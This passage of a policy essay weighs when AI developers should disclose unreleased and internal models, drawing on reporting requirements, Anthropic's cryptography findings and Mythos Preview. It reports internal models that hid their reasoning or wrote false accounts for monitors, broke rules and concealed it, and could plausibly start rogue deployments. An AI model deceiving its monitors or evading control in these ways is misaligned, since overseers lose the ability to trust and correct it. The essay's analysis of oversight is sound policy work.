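Charnock and colleagues would first ask how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards apply to them, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They see little downside to disclosing that proportion. They add that a fuller measure, which also tracked the defects reviewers found, might belong in a private report because it could reveal gaps in oversight. The proportion may be the most useful of these answers, since a company can describe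 excellent safeguards even if nobody reads thousands of the changes its models make.

They propose a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in a model card, because companies publish model cards only when they release something. Anthropic's Risk Reports already come close to this. The drawback is that a company whose internal use changes every week would either have to write reports constantly or decide that very few of the changes were significant.

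Charnock and colleagues concede that the reports would be hard for outsiders to verify, but believe developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since the written record could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic. The record can be used against a company only if someone discovers what really happened, and the company knows how few people could. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would have the same trouble proving that a statement was misleading.

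Outsiders can check internal models better if they have access to the models and safeguards. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses that would have been hard to find from a published summary. In 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first risk assessment to cover several companies' internal use.

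### Models known only by their results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the findings came from an "internal Claude research model".

The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems with a regular structure, including problems that two US encryption standards rely on. As keys get longer, the work the algorithm requires grows much more slowly than with earlier attacks, but it is slower than those attacks at the key lengths people use. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), running it would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

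Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a new panel of cryptographers, several panel members received the results on 16 November. The panel concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems.

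Readers got papers, proofs and an expert assessment of the mathematics, but no assessment of the model. Anthropic's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes at length, refers only to "unreleased Claude models" and mentions no system card. Anthropic said it had tested whether the attack could threaten real systems, but that test was of the algorithm and did not show how well the model could hack, how long it had worked without supervision or how many employees could use it.

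Four months earlier, Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings, including an attack that significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) identifies the model used as Mythos Preview, and readers could consult its 245-page model card to learn what else it could do. Anthropic did not name the November model, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the company's Risk Reports covers it.

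No rule clearly required a model card. SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party. Sharing a model's discoveries does not make the model itself available, so a company could presumably sell proofs or drug designs for years without publishing a report. If the November model exceeded the computing threshold, Anthropic would have to send California a private summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use. The 30-day rule in Anthropic's own policy covers only misalignment and automated research, so skill at breaking codes would not trigger it.

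A full system card might have been excessive for a research model that Anthropic may soon replace, but the company could have published a page on how the model compared with Mythos 5.2, what it was used for, who had access and what safeguards applied. The page would not have revealed an attack, and it would have answered the questions about abilities and safeguards, two of the four that Charnock and colleagues would ask first.

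Saying little also had a drawback, because for several days before the release people speculated that an AI company had broken modern encryption. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had let the fear spread and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. His complaint was about the findings, but uncertainty about an unnamed model can cause similar alarm.

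Secrecy is easier to justify when a discovery is immediately useful to attackers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had also tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to both internal and commercial models.

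Publishing the weaknesses themselves could have helped criminals and hostile states, but the companies could still tell the public that the weaknesses existed, that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that organisations should switch to them sooner. Charnock and colleagues recommend roughly this division, with a short public account and the sensitive details in private. It supports withholding a method, but not the fact that an internal model has a dangerous ability.

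OpenAI also has an unreleased model that outsiders know about through its mathematical results. Mills reports that it helped solve hundreds of problems. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Such results are unusually good evidence of ability because other people can check them without access to the model. They are almost no evidence of safety, since a proof can be valid even if the model ignored its instructions or tried to disable its monitoring while producing it.

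OpenAI's 2025 framework promises published results for "major deployments," but the company could argue that use by its own mathematicians is not one. At both companies, then, the public can learn that a model has done something no person had managed, and only later learn whether the company has the model under control.

### What staff fear, and what Amodei proposed

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills about unreleased models. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful ones could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would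 put profit first.

The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims against a system card. But neither company contradicted them when it replied to Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

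Two parts of Amodei's 30 November announcement apply before any release. One is a 14-day wait before a newly trained model is used to help research future models. The other is a call for mandatory risk assessments that cover internal use.

A fourteen-day wait is much longer than the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, but it might still be too short, since that model's worst behaviour emerged over several weeks of ordinary work. The wait also applies only to using a model to help design its successor, so the model could still cause trouble in other parts of the company during that time.

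A legal duty to assess internal models would go further than SB 53, which leaves each developer to describe its own approach. It would also protect a careful company from falling behind a domestic rival that skipped the assessments, though not a foreign one. Concern about falling behind rivals was part of Anthropic's reason for weakening its own commitments in February.

Any such law would face the problems that Kwon and Casper identified ten months earlier. Companies train and adjust internal models continuously, so they could dispute when a model is new enough to need an assessment. Regulators would need staff who understand the results and secure ways to handle trade secrets. A law that required assessments too early could burden harmless experiments. One alternative is to require an assessment once a model has used a fixed amount of computing power in operation. Regulators could check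 this amount more easily than a company's description of its own work, but a model might be dangerous well before it reached the threshold or still be harmless long after.

A law would also need an effective penalty. A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper suggest that a government could block a company's external releases until its internal use complied with the rules. That would put pressure on a company eager to sell its newest model, but much less on one that had already decided to keep it internal.

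## Comparing the cases: should the duty depend on who has access?

Developers have not reliably published more about the models they released more widely. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after opening the model to everyone, while Anthropic published 245 pages about a model it released to about fifty organisations.

| Release | Who had access | What the developer published | What authorities received | Which rule applied |
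|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | The public | Card after 22 days; severe-risk results by day 45 | Unknown | White House, G7 and Seoul promises |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, some of them weeks earlier | Full card on the day of the announcement | Government testers had early access | SB 53 if above the computing threshold; Anthropic's own policy; EU rules if anyone used it there |
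| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | About 20 companies | Card on the first day; fuller card 13 days later | A preview of the models; the partners' names | SB 53 if above the threshold |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026 | Vetted users | Card after release | Unknown | SB 53 if above the threshold and "substantially modified" |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Vetted security experts, then the public after 13 days | Card by the public release; long safety report in October | US government had early access | SB 53 if above the threshold |
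| Anthropic's unnamed cryptography model, November 2026 | Staff only | Research papers, no card | Drafts of the papers | No duty to publish; private summaries to California if above the threshold |

The figure for GPT-5.6 comes from Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), which also reported that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month. Axios wrote that the government had approved the companies, but OpenAI wrote in its card only that it had shared their participation with the government.

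### Reasons to let access decide

Fewer users mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to misuse a model. An app with 650 million users would include about 6,500 such people. Fifty organisations with 100 users each would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of including at least one. Ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice, also matter less when all the users are security engineers.

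The calculation assumes that only the chosen users get in. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) adds that they got in through an outside vendor's systems. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's location using leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks later.

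The restriction kept the number of users far below what a public release would have brought. But Anthropic had not vetted these people for access to Mythos, and the version it gave partners had fewer restrictions than a public model would have. The exposure argument is therefore sound for everyday failures but much weaker for severe harm, which one capable user may be enough to cause.

Another argument is that early versions change, so a card soon goes out of date. Developers can simply update or supplement the card, as Google and OpenAI have done. When Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it revised the card to cover both versions, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) warned readers that such updates would happen. In August 2026 OpenAI published a short supplement for revised GPT-5.6 models, which reported new tests and referred readers to the existing card for the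 safeguards. An outdated card with a date on it is still more useful than none, and the differences between versions can be informative. The argument is stronger for internal models, which may change every week.

Writing a card also takes time, which could delay people who want to test the model or use it to repair their software. But developers do much of this work anyway when they prepare a release. *Imagen 3* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper about an image generator, describes internal model cards that staff write before launch to record the main performance and safety results. Publishing such a card requires editing and legal review, but OpenAI did this for a release to about 20 companies. Testers need not wait, because California and New York exempt access that is mainly for evaluation.

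The more serious harm may be to quality. If a launch can't go ahead without a document, the staff writing it will be under pressure to finish on time even if it is poor, and safety researchers may have to drop other work to help. Some evidence also won't exist at launch. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes developers learning about a model's safety partly through early, small-scale deployment, and a card written on the first day can't include what they learn that way. These are good reasons to accept a shorter card at first and require an update later, but they don't justify publishing nothing.

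Some details in a model card might help attackers, such as a working jailbreak or the layout of a monitoring system, but a developer can report what a model can do without explaining how to make it do so. Anthropic did something similar with its hashes of unpatched flaws. Keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection, as METR concedes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, since thieves are less likely to look for something they have never heard of. The forum members' timing fits the worry that disclosure attracts thieves. But they reportedly relied on a contractor's access and information about where Anthropic kept its models, neither of which belongs in a model card.

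Finally, a developer can brief its partners privately. This may serve them better than a public card, because the developer can tell them things that would be unsafe to publish, but it doesn't inform anyone else. A private briefing would be an adequate substitute only if the partners bore all the risk, and a model that can break into other people's computers clearly puts those people at risk too.

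### Reasons to disregard it

Developers often restrict a model because they think it is dangerous. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Google gave Argon to security experts first for similar reasons. If developers could publish less when fewer people had access, the public would learn least about the models that worried their developers most. Restricted access is a weaker sign of danger for internal models, because companies also keep models internal when they are commercially valuable or are failed experiments.

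Some dangers also depend very little on the number of users. METR points out that a company can stop using a model or withdraw it from sale, but someone can still steal the weights for as long as they exist. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder. Restricting access therefore probably doesn't make theft more likely, but it doesn't remove the danger either.

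A company could also lose control of a model that has no customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to become easier for them within months.

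A model card can help prevent theft or loss of control only if someone reads it and acts on it, for example by pointing out a weak test or pressing the company to improve its monitoring. These risks are therefore a better argument for early testing and security than for publication alone. METR accordingly recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum, and disclose how they will manage the risks.

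The case for publication is stronger when the people at risk are not the people with access. METR observes that crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys mainly protect the buyer, so it makes sense to run them before the product goes on sale. But an accident in research on dangerous pathogens can harm people with no connection to the laboratory, and the precautions start long before there is any product. A model with strong hacking skills is more like the pathogen. METR argues that when a company imposes such a risk on people, they deserve to know what it is doing about it.

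Outsiders can also prepare only for what they know about. METR gives the example of an image generator without safeguards that can produce a convincing photograph of any scene. People who know about it can be suspicious of photographs, but if the developer keeps quiet, they are easier to fool. The newsletter Transformer complained in 2025 that nobody outside Google could tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro made biological weapons easier to build, because Google had published no model card for it. When Google did publish one, the biology results were fairly reassuring and the hacking results less so, but either finding would have been more useful in March. Warnings help only to a limited extent, though, as the European banks without access to Mythos Preview show.

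Developers choose how to label their releases, and a label such as Google's "experimental" does not necessarily restrict who can use the model. This rules out basing the duty to publish on the label, but not on who can actually use the model, which can be checked using contracts and login records.

Based on these arguments, who has access should probably affect how much a developer publishes and when, but not whether it publishes at all. If a model is released only to fifty security companies, its card could reasonably omit tests of how the model talks to distressed teenagers, but it should still report what the model could do to a hospital's network.

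### Four possible triggers

A rule must specify which event triggers the duty to publish. The table applies four possible triggers to two real models and to a hypothetical one used only inside the company that built it. The 30-day period in the last row is only an example.

| Trigger | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview | A model never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| General availability | 17 June 2025, 84 days after launch | Never | Never |
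| First outside user, other than evaluators | 25 March 2025 at the latest | 7 April 2026, or some weeks earlier if partners were already using it for their own work | Never |
| Capability threshold | When tests set off Google's cyber alert; never, if only a critical level counts | When Anthropic first measured its hacking ability; date not public | When the developer finds the capability |
| 30 days after first internal use | By launch day if staff began using it by 23 February 2025; actual date not public | 26 March 2026, counting from wide internal use | 30 days after staff begin using it |

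The one advantage of waiting for general availability is that the product has mostly stopped changing by then. Google used this trigger for its technical reports. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that this set Google apart from its rivals, and that Google also kept some safety findings for a separate audit. As a trigger for publishing safety results, general availability fails all three tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's users would have waited twelve weeks, and nobody would ever have received a card for Mythos Preview.

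In California and New York, the duty starts with the first outside user. Anthropic supported California's bill. More generally, *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that mandatory system cards would inform the public and give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further, while leaving companies free to move quickly. The first outside use is a single event with a date that an investigator can check against a contract. This trigger gives the right answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a reasonable one for Mythos Preview, although the exception for evaluation leaves room for argument about the early partners. But it never applies to a model that stays inside the company. It could make matters slightly worse, since a company that dislikes publishing can avoid the duty by keeping its best model to itself.

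A capability threshold would close that gap. A policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047 proposed one in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The public would be told when a company first observed a major new capability in a model, as measured by the company's own safety plan. The company would have to disclose only that the capability existed, not how it had achieved it, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. They didn't want only AI companies and a few senior officials to know that a system with world-changing abilities existed.

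The companies already have thresholds that such a rule could use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy in its original 2024 study included them. But the thresholds differ, and each company writes and interprets its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold but no critical level, so its test results would have required an announcement under a rule based on alert thresholds but not under one based on critical levels. The disagreement between Anthropic and METR over the research threshold shows how much can depend on interpretation. The developer might not stay anonymous for long, since only a few companies could have built the model.

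A threshold also doesn't measure how a model behaves. The public might have learned in February or March 2026 that some company had a model with exceptional hacking skills, but it would not have learned that early versions of the model sometimes broke rules and hid it. That behavior was at least as important for judging how safe the model was to use.

A deadline set at a fixed time after first internal use would cover every model, and the developer could not postpone it by changing a label or delaying a release. For Mythos Preview, a 30-day limit would have expired on 26 March, the day the press reported Anthropic's leaked draft. Readers could then have had test results alongside the company's alarming description, instead of getting the results twelve days later.

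First use is hard to define. A developer may produce dozens of variants in a month, and a few researchers may try each one before dropping most of them. A separate report on every variant would make the reports on important variants hard to find. Proposals of this kind therefore usually count the deadline from a change in risk. Anthropic's self-imposed 30-day rule for internal models is one example, though the company decides when the 30 days begin.

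Delaney and colleagues propose a tighter procedure. The developer first asks whether an internal model is riskier than anything it has released to the public, for example because the model is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If so, the developer asks whether its existing safety case, the argument and evidence that its internal use is acceptably safe, still holds. The case rests on whether the model has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. If the risk from any of these three has grown, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update. The developer must also write a new safety case after a serious unforeseen incident, and report quarterly to catch small changes that add up.

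If Anthropic's previous safety case became invalid when staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, an update would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the model card came out. Anthropic did not know about all of the model's worst behaviour by then, but later incidents could have led to further updates, which a single report on a fixed date would not provide. However, the developer would still judge whether its own safety case had failed, which is a weakness of this approach.

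METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls regular assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at public deployment. Regular assessments can cover a company's monitoring and its unreleased models together, but they can miss events. METR's first one covered mid-February to mid-March 2026 and came out on 19 May, six weeks after the Mythos Preview launch. A company could therefore publish regular reports and still owe the public information about a new model when it gives outsiders access.

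### A private report first and a public summary later

No single trigger works for all three models, and much of the disagreement about timing comes from treating private and public reports as the same thing. A developer can give a regulator sensitive, unfinished results early and publish a safer, more settled version later.

Several groups of researchers favour some form of this. Charnock and colleagues want a short public account and a fuller private one, and would let developers decide for now what goes in each. Delaney and colleagues would put information about rogue employees in a confidential annex, because describing how a company monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee. They compare this information to the results of penetration tests (attacks on a company's systems by hired hackers), which companies rarely publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from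 the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests removing developers' names from some damaging information. Under its voluntary version, companies could back a promise to take part with upfront payments, somewhat like a bond.

Medicine and software security have long separated early notice from full disclosure. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many American clinical trials to register them publicly within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Results are generally due within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, so people can notice when a trial has ended and its results are missing. In software, researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days. METR draws the same comparison and says responsible disclosure need not mean announcing a dangerous capability immediately. In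 both fields, the deadline matters because it prevents a temporary delay from becoming permanent secrecy.

Suppose a law required a private report within 14 days of wide internal use, and a public summary at the first outside use or after 90 days, whichever came first. For Mythos Preview, the private report would have been due on 10 March and the summary by 7 April, or earlier if the first partners were already using the model for their own security work. Google would have owed a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25 March 2025, and could have followed it with the technical report in June. A company that kept a model internal would have to publish a summary after 90 days if staff were still using it. The law would need to exempt details that could help an attacker, but the company would still have to disclose that the model existed and what kind of danger it posed.

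Parts of this system already exist, since the EU's AI Office and California receive private reports. But neither the EU's Code nor California's law sets a date for releasing a public version of those reports.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was a small trial of the mixed design. METR could read the internal models' unedited reasoning, and it wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, but they could not veto the joint report it then published. The public learned far more about internal models than it would have from the companies' product announcements.

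The trial also showed the weaknesses of voluntary participation. Before approving the release of its information, any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that it needed good relations with the companies and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant. A legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing quietly, but it would not guarantee a frank report, and the regulator would need staff who could understand the report.

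A private reader with access to the model could also produce a second set of test results, which a publication deadline would not provide. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2 per cent of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases. Most of these were not safety tests of frontier models, so the figures don't show that system cards are wrong, but they do show how seldom anyone publishes a second result to compare with the first. The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 supplied some evidence of that kind.
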